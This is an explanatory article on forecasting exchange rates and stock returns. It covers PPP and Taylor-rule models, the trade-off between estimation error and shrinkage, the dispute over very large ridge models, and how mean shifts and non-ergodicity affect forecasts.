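Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the theory that exchange rates tend towards levels at which goods cost about the same in different countries. A Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor, describes how a central bank sets interest rates. In a simple version,

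i = β₁ × output gap + β₂ × inflation

where the output gap is the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. A Taylor-rule forecast uses differences between two countries' inflation rates and output gaps to predict the exchange rate, because these differences indicate where interest rates are heading. The idea is plausible and individual studies have reported successes with it. Across the whole collection, however, such forecasts did no better than the monetary models they were meant to improve on.

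The estimates compare groups of models with each other, so a 7 percent advantage for PPP does not mean that PPP beats the random walk by 7 percent. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages, a linear PPP model's error is about the same as the random walk's one month ahead and 5 to 10 percent smaller three years ahead.

Even these results may be too favourable to fundamentals. The studies reuse many of the same currencies and years, so their 8,413 errors provide much less evidence than 8,413 independent errors would. Researchers usually try several specifications, and those that work are more likely to be published. Jackson and Magkonis interpret the better results in top journals as a sign of publication bias, although better journals may also attract better models. When they allowed for similarities between errors from the same study, the advantage of PPP fell slightly but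 remained, while the link between top journals and better results was no longer statistically significant. Studies of later periods did not report smaller relative errors than studies of earlier ones.

### Machine learning at one month

*Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction* (Filippou, Rapach and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result at a one-month horizon. It forecasts the dollar against ten currencies from 1995 to September 2020, with a later start for the euro. The model has 70 predictors, which combine ten characteristics of each country, such as inflation and interest rates relative to the United States, with six measures of global conditions. It includes every product of a characteristic and a global measure, so the effect of inflation, for example, can depend on how turbulent currency markets are.

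With so many predictors, an ordinary regression would fit a lot of noise. Filippou and colleagues used an elastic net, which shrinks coefficients towards zero and removes some entirely, and averaged its forecasts with those of a neural network. They also assumed each predictor has the same effect on every currency. The combined forecast had an out-of-sample R² of 1.86 percent relative to a no-change forecast across the ten currencies, and 3.41 percent for the pound.

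An R² of 1.86 percent means the typical error is about 0.9 percent smaller, so an error of 3 percent a month becomes 2.97 percent. In a simulated portfolio, using the machine-learning forecasts instead of no-change forecasts still gave an investor a benefit equivalent to an extra 2 to 4.5 percent a year, after allowing for risk. Accuracy improved most during financial turmoil, when inflation and interest rate differences were more closely related to later exchange rates.

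The forecasts used only past data, but the researchers designed the model knowing what had happened in most of the test period. They were presenting the work at conferences by 2019. Several of their global measures come from research published after 2010, so a forecaster in 1995 would not have known to choose them. Data from after September 2020 would provide a stricter test.

Aysun and Guldi (2026), in *Revisiting exchange rate predictability*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They forecast the monthly dollar-pound rate one month ahead with random forests, neural networks, gradient boosting, LASSO (a regression that drops weak predictors) and a linear support-vector method. They averaged forecasts from several random starts to reduce the role of luck in training.

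The machine-learning methods did not improve forecasts of the exchange rate's level and were usually less accurate than ARIMA. For monthly percentage changes, all five types of machine-learning method consistently beat the random-walk benchmark, but only neural networks with one particular design reliably beat ARIMA. Adjusting the data according to PPP and interest parity improved the forecasts of both machine-learning and classical methods but did not change their ranking. These conclusions held across other currencies, data frequencies and settings.

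Forecasting the change and forecasting the level are the same task, so the results for the two may differ because training on changes worked better. But if the random-walk benchmark for changes repeated last month's change, it was as weak as repeating yesterday's return. The comparison with ARIMA is therefore more informative, and it gives little reason to prefer machine learning. Kilic, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, also finds that very large regressions fail on currencies.

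### Why longer horizons could help

PPP forecasts start from the real exchange rate, which adjusts for prices in the two countries:

qₜ = sₜ + pₜ\* − pₜ

Here p and p\* are the logarithms of domestic and foreign prices. If q is above its long-run average, the foreign currency is unusually expensive, and a PPP forecast predicts that it will fall. Slower inflation abroad could instead bring q down with no change in the exchange rate, but several studies have found that exchange rate movements account for much of the adjustment.

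Bakker (2024), in *Reconciling Random Walks and Predictability*, gives a general version of this idea. The exchange rate is the sum of a slow-moving random walk μ and a temporary component c that returns to zero:

sₜ = μₜ + cₜ

If a fraction ρ(h) of the temporary component normally remains after h months, the expected change is

Eₜ[sₜ₊ₕ − sₜ] = −(1 − ρ(h))cₜ

Suppose a currency has risen 20 percent above its equilibrium. If 18 points of the rise are temporary, the currency should eventually fall by about 18 points, but if only 2 are temporary, it should fall by 2.

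In an invented example of how predictability depends on the horizon, the random walk and the temporary component each receive independent monthly shocks with a standard deviation of 2 percent. Each month, 98 percent of the temporary component carries over to the next, so half of it disappears in just under three years.

| Horizon | Typical movement | Highest possible R² against no change |
|---|---|---|
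| 1 month | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 9.6% | 5% |
| 3 years | 16% | 11% |
| 5 years | 20% | 13% |
| 10 years | 26% | 13% |
| 20 years | 34% | 9% |

After one month, hardly any of the temporary component has disappeared. Over decades all of it disappears, but the random walk moves so far that knowing the temporary component improves the forecast less. These figures are upper limits because they assume the forecaster knows how much of today's rate is temporary.

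Bakker tested the idea on nine currencies against the dollar from 2005 to 2024. Each forecast was the change that surveyed professional forecasters expected over the next year, multiplied by a fixed number for each horizon: 1 for one year, 1.5 for two, 2 for three, 2.25 for four and 2.5 for five. The table gives the mean squared errors as a ratio to the no-change forecast's, with the averages calculated from Bakker's figures for each currency.

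| Horizon | Average ratio | Range | Currencies that beat no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.01 | 0.88 to 1.28 | 4 of 9 |
| 2 years | 0.96 | 0.70 to 1.16 | 5 of 9 |
| 3 years | 0.96 | 0.67 to 1.21 | 6 of 9 |
| 4 years | 0.83 | 0.61 to 1.05 | 8 of 9 |
| 5 years | 0.74 | 0.51 to 0.95 | 9 of 9 |

The best five-year ratio, 0.51 for the yen, means the typical error was 29 percent smaller. At one year, the survey forecasts were on average no more accurate than a forecast of no change, even though forecasters often expected large movements.

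The survey answers were available in real time, and at a five-year horizon, forecasts using any multiplier from 1 to 3 beat the no-change forecast for every currency. But Bakker chose the multipliers after presenting regressions on data from 2000 to 2024, which include the whole test period. The test also contains only four separate five-year periods. All nine exchange rates are against the dollar, so one long rise or fall in its value could make the forecasts succeed for most of them at once.

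### The problem of too few long periods

Engel and Wu (2023), in *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, show how misleading such short records can be. They forecast the dollar against nine other major currencies using monthly data from January 1999 to March 2020. One of their models uses nothing but the current level of the exchange rate:

sₜ₊ₕ − sₜ = α + βsₜ + error

At a five-year horizon, this regression had an in-sample R² of 0.76 for the average of the currencies. It also fitted better than financial variables that other researchers had proposed, such as measures of market volatility and credit risk. Standard tests of out-of-sample forecasts gave highly significant results too.

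A random walk can produce the same pattern. Every finite sample has a highest and a lowest point, and all values after the highest point must be lower. A regression on that sample will therefore tend to find that high values come before falls, even if the next step was always unpredictable. The effect is large with 21 years of data and five-year changes.

To measure the bias, Engel and Wu simulated random walks and applied the same regressions and tests to them. After comparing the real results with the simulated ones, they generally could not reject a random walk, either in sample or out of sample. Many of the results were close, so they do not rule out long-run predictability. Engel and Wu recommend that any economic model at least forecast better than the exchange rate's own level does, and that researchers correct for the bias before claiming success.

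Their warning also applies to Bakker's results. Forecasters in the surveys tended to expect a currency to fall when it was high and rise when it was low, so their answers contain much of the same information as the exchange rate's level. Bakker did not fit the multipliers by regression, which limits the bias, but the two studies cover mostly the same years and the same long swings in the dollar. Much of the earlier evidence for PPP is more independent because it comes from before 2000, though Meese and Rogoff's PPP equation was clearly less accurate than a random walk at twelve months in the late 1970s.

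### What survives at one month and at several years

For a one-month forecast, the no-change forecast is still the sensible default. No single fundamental has beaten it consistently across currencies and periods. Filippou and colleagues give the best reason to think that a combination of many fundamentals contains some information, but it reduces the typical error by less than 1 percent, and the improvement is uneven over time.

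The case for a partial return towards PPP is stronger over three to five years, because theory, the published tests and Bakker's forecasts all support it. The size of the effect is uncertain, since major currencies have floated for only about ten five-year periods. A forecaster can allow for this by making a smaller adjustment. Suppose a currency is 20 percent below its PPP level, and half of the gap would close within three years if it were temporary. If the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the gap is permanent, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a rise of 5 percent. A typical three-year movement in the invented example is about 16 percent, so the currency could easily fall further.

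## How estimation error outweighs a weak signal

To use a predictor, a forecaster must estimate how strongly returns respond to it. When returns are noisy, the error in that estimate can reduce accuracy by more than the predictor improves it, even if the predictor is genuine and its effect never changes. The no-change forecast avoids this error because it has no coefficients to estimate.

### The ceiling on accuracy

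Split the next return into its long-run average μ, a part x that a perfect forecaster could predict today, and noise ε that nobody could predict:

rₜ₊₁ = μ + xₜ + εₜ₊₁

If x has mean zero and ε is uncorrelated with it, the variance of returns is σₓ² + σ_ε². The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is σₓ²/σ_ε². It differs from Koopman's q, which compares permanent with temporary price movements.

As noted earlier, the highest possible R² relative to the mean is the predictable part's share of this total:

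R² = σₓ² / (σₓ² + σ_ε²) = SNR / (1 + SNR)

Rearranging gives SNR = R²/(1 − R²), so the two are almost equal when both are small.

The examples below use a monthly R² of 0.5 percent, which is realistic for the stock market. Campbell and Thompson measured an out-of-sample R² of 0.43 percent for one of their better predictors, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to current prices. At an R² of 0.5 percent, and with Nau's monthly average of 0.57 percent and standard deviation of 4.2 percent for the S&P 500, the ideal forecast would usually lie between about 0.3 and 0.9 percent, while the return itself would usually lie between −3.6 and 4.8 percent.

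### The cost of each coefficient

In practice the forecaster has to estimate x. Suppose x = βz, where z is a predictor with mean zero and variance 1. A regression on T past months estimates β with an error whose variance is about σ_ε²/T. This adds an error of (β̂ − β)z to the forecast, and the mean square of that added error is also about σ_ε²/T.

With k uncorrelated predictors, the extra errors add up:

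MSE(regression) ≈ σ_ε²(1 + k/T)

MSE(mean) = σ_ε²(1 + SNR)

Estimating μ adds about the same amount to both forecasters' errors, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Correlation between the predictors doesn't change the result either, because a regression on correlated predictors gives the same forecasts as one on uncorrelated combinations of them.

The true model therefore beats the historical mean, on average, only if

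R² / (1 − R²) > k/T

At an R² of 0.5 percent, the left side is 0.005025. One predictor needs 1/0.005025 = 199 months of data to break even, or about 17 years. Ten predictors with the same combined R² need 1,990 months, or about 166 years.

The expected out-of-sample R² is 1 − (1 − R²)(1 + k/T), or about R² − k/T. With ten predictors and 20 years of data, it is −3.6 percent, even though the model is correct. The formula overstates the expected R² when T is not much larger than k. For normally distributed predictors, estimation error adds exactly k/(T − k − 1) times the noise variance instead of k/T, so estimating seven coefficients on 12 months of data adds 175 percent of the noise variance instead of 58 percent.

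At the break-even point, the expected t-statistic of a single predictor is about 1. Reaching 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance, takes four times as much data, or 66 years. A predictor can therefore start to improve forecasts decades before anyone can show convincingly that it works.

Daily data don't help if the predictor changes slowly. A month has about 21 trading days, which gives 21 times as many observations, but each has only about a 21st of the monthly signal-to-noise ratio. The break-even point is then 4,179 days, or still 199 months. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, also says that with persistent predictors, the length of the period the data cover is what counts.

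Estimation error also affects how to interpret out-of-sample tests. Campbell and Thompson point out that if returns are unpredictable, a predictive regression should have a negative out-of-sample R², because it estimates one more coefficient than the historical-mean benchmark. An R² of zero is therefore weak evidence that the predictor contains information. The Clark-West test, which many studies use, corrects for this by subtracting the squared difference between the two forecasts from the regression's squared error. A significant result suggests that the predictors contain information about returns, but the regression's forecasts may still have been less accurate than the benchmark's.

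### What a small R² is worth

An R² can be converted into a hit rate, the share of months in which the forecast is on the correct side of the average return. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed,

hit rate = ½ + arcsin(√R²)/π

A forecast with an R² of 0.5 percent gets the direction of returns right about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. It would take more than 160 years of monthly forecasts for that hit rate to be two standard errors above 50 percent.

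Forecasting whether the market will rise is a different task. If monthly returns are normally distributed with Nau's average and standard deviation, about 55 percent of them are positive, so always forecasting a rise would be right about that often without any predictor.

A hit rate of 52 percent can still be valuable to an investor. Campbell and Thompson consider someone who weighs the average return on a portfolio against its variance. Without a predictor, this investor always keeps the same share of the portfolio in stocks. With one, the investor holds more when the forecast is high and less when it is low. The average return above the safe interest rate is

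Without the predictor: S²/γ

With the predictor: (S² + R²) / [γ(1 − R²)]

γ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk, and S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of stocks. When R² and S² are both small, the proportional gain is close to R²/S². In Campbell and Thompson's data since 1871, S was 0.108, so S² was about 1.2 percent, and an R² of 0.5 percent would raise the average excess return by a little over 40 percent. For the predictor with an R² of 0.43 percent, they calculate an increase of 36 percent, or about 1.7 percentage points a year for an investor with a γ of 3.

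These figures overstate the benefit because the investor also takes more risk. In a more realistic calculation, Campbell and Thompson deducted a penalty for that risk and kept the share in stocks between 0 and 150 percent. Many of the gains were then around 0.5 percentage points a year, before trading costs. The calculation of the ideal gain also assumes that the investor knows β, so it leaves out the loss from estimating β with error.

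Forecasters are unlikely to avoid this problem by finding a much stronger predictor. By the same formula, a monthly R² of 5 percent would raise the average excess return more than fivefold. Campbell and Thompson consider regressions with a large R² too profitable to believe, because traders would compete such gains away.

### Forty-six predictors of the stock market

Researchers have proposed dozens of predictors for the equity premium, the return on the stock market above the safe interest rate. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch (2004) tested many of them out of sample, including dividend yields, interest rates and the amount of new shares that companies issue. None would have helped an investor beat the historical mean, and most would have made forecasts worse. The journal version appeared in 2008. Campbell and Thompson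 published more favourable results that year, using restricted coefficients.

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) used data to the end of 2021 to test the 17 original variables and 29 new ones from 26 papers published after the 2008 study. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a significant relation to returns even in sample. Half of the rest performed poorly out of sample.

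Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version with data to 2020, lists the results for each variable. For 33 of the 46 variables, the out-of-sample R² was negative in every test. Only five had significant results both in sample and out of sample in at least one test. The table shows these five and two notable failures, with two figures where the researchers ran two versions of a test.

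| Predictor | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals | 12.8% and 9.6% | 16.7% and 12.5% |
| Consumption growth | 6.4% and 11.9% | 6.9% and 4.9% |
| Investment relative to capital | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Corporate cash flow | 4.9% and 10.5% | −7.3% and 5.2% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Kelly and Pruitt's valuation factor | 3.8% | −2.2% |
| Consumption relative to wealth | 0.2% | −11.6% |

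Accruals are the part of companies' reported profits that they have not yet received in cash. The accruals results use annual data and the investment results use quarterly data. R² tends to be higher over longer periods, so these figures are not comparable with a monthly R².

Accruals and investment have the strongest record, but even their results are probably too favourable. The data include the periods in which researchers discovered the variables, and with 46 candidates, about two would pass a test at the 5 percent level by luck. A high annual R² also rests on only 50 separate yearly observations in half a century of data.

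The ratio of consumption to wealth shows how extra coefficients can make forecasts worse. Campbell and Thompson found that it fit strikingly well in-sample but failed out of sample, which they attributed to the difficulty of estimating its three components from a short history. In the later data, its coefficient also had opposite signs in the first and second halves of the sample, so a changing relationship may partly explain the failure.

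### Shrinkage

A forecaster can reduce estimation error by taking coefficients from theory instead of from past returns. Campbell and Thompson did this with a standard formula for the value of a company that grows at a constant rate:

Expected return = dividend yield + (1 − payout ratio) × return on equity

The payout ratio is the share of profits that companies pay as dividends. They reinvest the rest, and the second term is the resulting growth. With a dividend yield of 3 percent, a payout ratio of one half and a return on equity of 6 percent, the forecast is 6 percent a year.

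Campbell and Thompson tested this formula with several valuation ratios. The monthly out-of-sample R² ranged from −0.66 to 0.32 percent when they estimated the coefficients freely, and from 0.24 to 0.97 percent when they fixed the coefficients at their theoretical values. Real companies don't grow at a constant rate, but a restriction that is somewhat wrong can still improve forecasts if it removes more estimation error than it adds bias.

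Shrinkage is a milder version of this idea. The forecaster estimates a coefficient and then multiplies it by a number c between 0 and 1. For one predictor, the error beyond the unavoidable noise, as a fraction of the noise variance, is

(1 − c)² SNR + c²/T

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking the coefficient, and the second is the estimation error that remains. The sum is smallest when

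c = T / (T + 1/SNR)

At an R² of 0.5 percent, 1/SNR is 199. A forecaster with 199 months of data should therefore halve the estimated coefficient, and one with 120 months should keep 38 percent of it.

Ridge regression applies shrinkage to many coefficients at once. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ(return − forecast)² + λΣβ²

Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the predictors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, ridge multiplies each ordinary least-squares estimate by T/(T + λ), where T is the number of months of data. When k predictors are equally strong, the best λ is k/SNR, which is also the number of months an ordinary regression needs to match a forecast that ignores the predictors.

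The next table gives the expected out-of-sample R² relative to the mean when the true R² is 0.5 percent.

| Months of data | One predictor, ordinary | One predictor, best ridge | Ten predictors, ordinary | Ten predictors, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −0.33% | 0.19% | −7.8% | 0.03% |
| 240 | 0.09% | 0.27% | −3.6% | 0.05% |
| 600 | 0.33% | 0.38% | −1.2% | 0.12% |
| 1,200 | 0.42% | 0.43% | −0.33% | 0.19% |

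With the best penalty, the model beats the mean at every sample size. But with ten predictors and 20 years of data, it captures only about a tenth of the available signal, and its forecasts barely differ from the mean.

The results in the table also depend on the forecaster knowing the signal-to-noise ratio, which is hard to estimate. Shrinking too much is safer than shrinking too little. Any c below twice the best value still beats the mean on average, while any c above that threshold does worse than the mean. With one predictor and 120 months, for example, the best λ is 199. A λ of 1,000 still gives an expected R² of 0.09 percent, whereas a λ of 20 gives −0.12 percent.

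### The dispute over very large models

Ridge regression also works when a model has more coefficients than observations. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argues that such models can forecast stock returns much better than small ones, and that research with small models has severely understated how predictable returns are. Kelly's slides, *The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), contrast this with the textbook advice to use as few parameters as possible. Kelly works at Yale and at the investment firm AQR Capital Management, which may use similar methods in some of its strategies.

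Their main test forecasts the monthly return on the US stock market from 15 variables, most of them from Goyal and Welch's data. They turn the 15 variables into as many as 12,000 "random Fourier features". Each pair of features is

sin(2ω′x) and cos(2ω′x)

Here x is the list of 15 variables and ω is a list of random weights, so ω′x is a randomly weighted sum of the variables. A regression on enough of these features can approximate almost any smooth relationship between the variables and returns.

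The most surprising results came from regressions trained on only 12 months of data. With 12,000 features and 12 returns, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those returns perfectly. The method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, or shrinks the coefficients further with a ridge penalty.

The k/T formula doesn't apply here because it assumes more observations than coefficients. As the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations, the error of an ordinary regression rises sharply. Beyond that point, choosing the smallest coefficients that fit the data limits how much the forecasts can vary, and the error falls again.

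Kelly and colleagues judged the forecasts by simulating an investor who bought or sold the market in proportion to each forecast. When Nagel reproduced their test, the strategy had an annual information ratio of 0.30. The information ratio is the average return not explained by exposure to the market, divided by the standard deviation of that unexplained return. An earlier abstract of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* attributed the gains largely to the models' ability to predict recessions.

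Nagel gives a simpler explanation. Whenever a regression has more features than months, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window:

r̂ₜ₊₁ = w₁rₜ + w₂rₜ₋₁ + … + w₁₂rₜ₋₁₁

A past return gets more weight if the predictors just before it were similar to today's. With very many random features, the similarity between two months is approximately e^(−2d²), where d is the distance between their predictors. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. (The original test also rescales the features, which changes the formula slightly.)

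With decades of data, such a model could find earlier periods that resembled the present and average the returns that followed them. In a 12-month window, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because variables such as the dividend yield change slowly. Recent returns therefore get the most weight, and the forecast becomes a momentum rule that buys after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, months become less similar to each other and all the weights shrink, so the strategy takes smaller positions. Volatility is usually low outside recessions, which could explain why the strategy seemed to anticipate them.

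To test this explanation, Nagel built a momentum rule that uses no regression. It takes a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns, with weights falling linearly from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the result by the variance of the predictors. The rule did better than the large model, as the table shows. It also accounted for about two-thirds of the large model's excess return, and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

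| Data | Information ratio, large model | Information ratio, momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered so that they tend to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictors with scrambled shocks | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The figure in the first row is slightly lower than the 0.30 above because Nagel dropped a step that rescaled returns by their recent volatility. This rescaling can create a little false predictability.

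In the second row, Nagel added artificial movements to the returns so that rises tended to come before falls. A model that had found momentum in the data should have dropped it when the pattern reversed, but the large model kept buying after rises and lost money. In the third row, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor. This destroyed most of the predictors' information about returns but kept their persistence and volatility, and the strategy performed almost as well as before.

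Nagel also calculated how much a regression could learn from 12 months of data if returns really did depend on 12,000 features. Twelve observations reveal only 12 of the 12,000 directions in which the predictors can vary. The strategy's annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.10 even without noise, and about 0.02 with a realistic amount of noise.

*Virtue or Mirage?* (Kılıç, 2026) summarises two objections that the economist Daniel Buncic raised to the original test. First, the regressions had no intercept. Second, Kelly and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 random sets of features, measured the performance of each and averaged the results, whereas an investor would have to average the forecasts and then trade on the average. When Buncic added an intercept and averaged the forecasts, performance no longer rose steadily with the number of features, and simpler models often did best.

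Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the evidence. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters per observation, from effective complexity, which accounts for shrinkage. They answer Buncic's second objection by arguing that averaging the forecasts of many small models creates a large model, so Buncic's results don't favour simplicity. This is a reasonable defence of large models in general, but it doesn't show that any one model needs thousands of features.

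According to the seminar slides *Virtue of Complexity* (2025) from Seoul National University, they defend leaving out the intercept because this keeps momentum out of the forecast. An intercept estimated on 12 months would contain the past year's average return. But if Nagel is right, the features bring momentum back in. Elmore and Strauss (2025) similarly found that, with a large ridge penalty, forecasts from a 12-month window had a correlation of 97.5 percent with the average return over the past 12 months.

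Malamud and Kelly also ran the model on artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but had constant volatility, and it performed poorly. Nagel points out that the constant volatility removed the volatility timing as well, so the poor performance may not mean that the real predictors contain useful information. Nagel's scrambled predictors are the better test because they kept the changes in volatility.

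For 12-month windows, the evidence strongly favours Nagel's explanation. The wider question remains open, because Nagel agrees that a large model with suitable shrinkage can beat a small one that leaves out useful predictors. The disagreement is over how much anyone can learn from the available data.

A failed forecast also doesn't prove that returns are unpredictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses a fitted model's performance to estimate a lower bound on true predictability, which can be higher than the model's own R². This fits the earlier example, in which a true R² of 0.5 percent produced an out-of-sample R² of −3.6 percent. But investors can't trade on a relationship if there isn't enough data to estimate it.

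### Twelve thousand features on eight currencies

Kılıç tested the same method on exchange rates, forecasting the monthly change in the dollar's value against eight currencies. One version used four monetary predictors: differences between countries in money growth, interest rates, inflation and output. The other used seven Taylor-rule predictors, including interest rates, output gaps and the real exchange rate. In each version, Kılıç compared an ordinary regression on the predictors with a ridge regression on 12,000 random features made from them. Both regressions use the same data, so any difference in accuracy comes from the method.

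The design also addresses several of the objections to the stock market tests. Kılıç averaged the forecasts from 1,000 random sets of features before measuring their accuracy, left the features unscaled, and ran every test with and without an intercept.

The table gives the average out-of-sample R² across the eight currencies, calculated from Kılıç's figures for each currency. The benchmark is the no-change forecast when there is no intercept and a random walk with drift when there is one. The third column shows the loss of accuracy from estimation error that the simple formula predicts for the ordinary regression.

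| Predictors | Months of training data | k/T | Ordinary regression | Large ridge model | Large ridge model with intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 12 | 33% | −91% | −7.2% | −10.9% |
| | 60 | 6.7% | −9.3% | −1.9% | −2.6% |
| | 120 | 3.3% | −3.0% | −0.6% | −0.9% |
| Taylor rule | 12 | 58% | −899% | −4.5% | −11.9% |
| | 60 | 11.7% | −24% | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| | 120 | 5.8% | −9.7% | 0.2% | −0.8% |

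With 60 or 120 months of data, the ordinary regression on monetary predictors loses about as much accuracy as k/T predicts for a model with no useful signal. The losses are larger for the Taylor-rule predictors, probably because interest rates and real exchange rates can drift far outside their range in a short training window, so that a small error in a coefficient produces a large error in the forecast.

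With Taylor-rule predictors and 12 months of data, the large model had a mean squared error 81 to 97 percent lower than the ordinary regression's, depending on the currency. But most of this improvement came from pulling extreme forecasts towards zero, which the no-change forecast does without any data.

The large model had 12,000 coefficients but was far less flexible than an unrestricted model of that size. Kılıç measured its effective degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of unrestricted coefficients that would fit the past equally well. With Taylor-rule predictors and 120 months of data, that number was about five. As Kılıç lightened the penalty, it rose to up to 60, and the model's advantage over ordinary regression shrank and eventually reversed. Shrinkage therefore explains the improvement better than complexity does.

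A different penalty might have suited currencies better, so Kılıç repeated the test with penalties from a thousandth of the original to a thousand times as large. Kılıç reports that the average R² against the random walk was below zero at every penalty, for both sets of predictors and all three training periods. However, the figures for individual currencies average slightly above zero, at 0.2 percent, for the Taylor-rule model with the original penalty, 120 months of data and no intercept. With an intercept, the average is −0.8 percent. As the penalty grows, the forecasts approach no change and the R² approaches zero.

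The Taylor-rule model forecast some currencies better than the average. Without an intercept, it had an R² of 0.6 to 1.5 percent for the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen with 60 or 120 months of data. The yen result was the most robust, at 1.3 percent with 120 months whether or not the model had an intercept. The Clark-West test was significant for all three currencies in both versions, so their predictors may contain some information. But with eight currencies, two sets of predictors and three training periods, a few good results are likely even without a real signal.

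Kılıç also estimated the strength of the signal in each feature and found it indistinguishable from zero. The estimate implies that the best penalty for currencies is at least a trillion times the one used for stocks. That number is unreliable, because the estimated signal falls as the penalty used to calculate it rises, and the true signal can't depend on the forecaster's choice of penalty. The comparison with the random walk is stronger evidence that the signal is weak.

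The large Taylor-rule model at first appeared to have skill in a simulated trading strategy. With 120 months of data and no intercept, an equally weighted portfolio of the currencies had a statistically significant Sharpe ratio of 0.38, but adding an intercept reduced it to 0.07. Without an intercept, the coefficients on the features had absorbed each currency's average rise or fall, so most of the apparent skill came from following past drift.

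## How changing relationships and non-ergodicity defeat fitted models

A longer history reduces estimation error only if the relationship the forecaster is estimating stays the same. Critics of market forecasting argue that it may change because prices are non-stationary, economies undergo structural breaks, and markets are non-ergodic. These properties affect forecasts differently, though people often treat them as one.

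### Non-stationary prices

A series is stationary if its average, variance and the correlations between its values at different dates stay the same over time. A random walk is not stationary, because its variance grows with every step, so an average of its past prices is a poor forecast. If a price follows a random walk, forecasting tomorrow's price with the average of the last 250 daily prices gives a mean squared error about 84 times as large as forecasting it with the latest price.

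Taking differences, as ARIMA models with d = 1 do, solves this problem because the daily changes of a random walk have a constant mean and can have a constant variance.

Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, distinguish this slow accumulation of shocks from a location shift, which is a sudden and lasting change in a series' mean. Differencing turns a jump in the level into one unusual change, and a lasting change in the growth rate into a shift in the average change. A share that loses a fifth of its value overnight therefore has one very bad return, and its later returns may look like the earlier ones. But returns can also have a structural break, either in their average or in their relation to a predictor, and differencing prices does not remove it.

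### Three meanings of non-ergodicity

In statistics, a process is non-ergodic if an average over one long history need not converge to the average over all possible histories. Suppose each stock market starts with an average monthly return of either 0.2 or 1 percent, with equal probability, and keeps it forever. The average over all possible markets is 0.6 percent, but the average over any one market's history converges to either 0.2 or 1 percent.

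A forecaster in one of these markets does not need the 0.6 percent, because the next return depends on that market's own average, which can be estimated better as its history grows. This kind of non-ergodicity misleads someone who uses one country's record to predict returns in another, but it does not make the first country's returns harder to forecast. The level of a random walk is also non-ergodic, and the best forecast of it is the latest price.

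The physicist Ole Peters applies the idea to the growth of wealth. In a well-known example, a player's wealth rises by 50 percent if a coin lands heads and falls by 40 percent if it lands tails. The expected gain is 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who keeps betting everything typically loses about 5 percent a round. After 20 rounds, players who started with 100 have an average of 265 and a median of 35, and only a quarter of them are ahead.

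Anyone who knows the odds of this gamble can calculate the best forecast of final wealth, which is 265 for squared error and 35 for absolute error. Peters's point is about which average should guide someone who reinvests, and therefore how much they should bet. For a share with an average daily return of 0.03 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent, the mean and median forecasts of tomorrow's price differ by only about 0.005 percent. Yet two investors using the same forecast could see their wealth grow at different rates. If borrowing were free, one who borrowed to hold six times their wealth in the share would typically see long-run growth of about zero, while one who did not borrow would see about 0.025 percent a day.

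The economist Paul Davidson, following John Maynard Keynes, used "non-ergodicity" more broadly, to mean that the future cannot be inferred from past frequencies because people's decisions create it. Keynes's examples of such uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years.

Davidson's claim bears on the accuracy of every forecasting method. If past frequencies are no guide to the future, the no-change forecast's good record doesn't show that it will keep doing well. The claim doesn't specify how often or how much relationships change, so it cannot explain why a fitted model should lose to the no-change forecast. It is also hard to test, because an unchanging process with rare upheavals could produce the same history. Research on structural breaks makes more specific assumptions and reaches testable conclusions.

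### What happens after a mean shifts

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, argue that shifts in the mean do more damage to economic forecasts than any other kind of change. Most fitted models contain a fixed long-run average and predict that the series will return to it. After the true average moves, they keep predicting a return to the old one.

Suppose a series x follows

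xₜ₊₁ = m + ρ(xₜ − m) + εₜ₊₁

with a mean m of 100, a ρ of 0.5 and shocks with a standard deviation of 3. Then the whole series jumps by 10, and the new mean is 110. Without shocks, the values would be 100, 110, 110 and 110. A forecaster who still uses the old model forecasts 100 for the first of the new values and 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 105 for each one after that. The no-change forecast is 100 for the first and 110 from then on.

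The third row of the table uses an intercept correction, a common adjustment that adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. The last two columns include the shocks.

| Forecast | First error | Second error | Third error | MSE without a shift | MSE long after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 34 |
| No change | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Old model, corrected | 10 | −5 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

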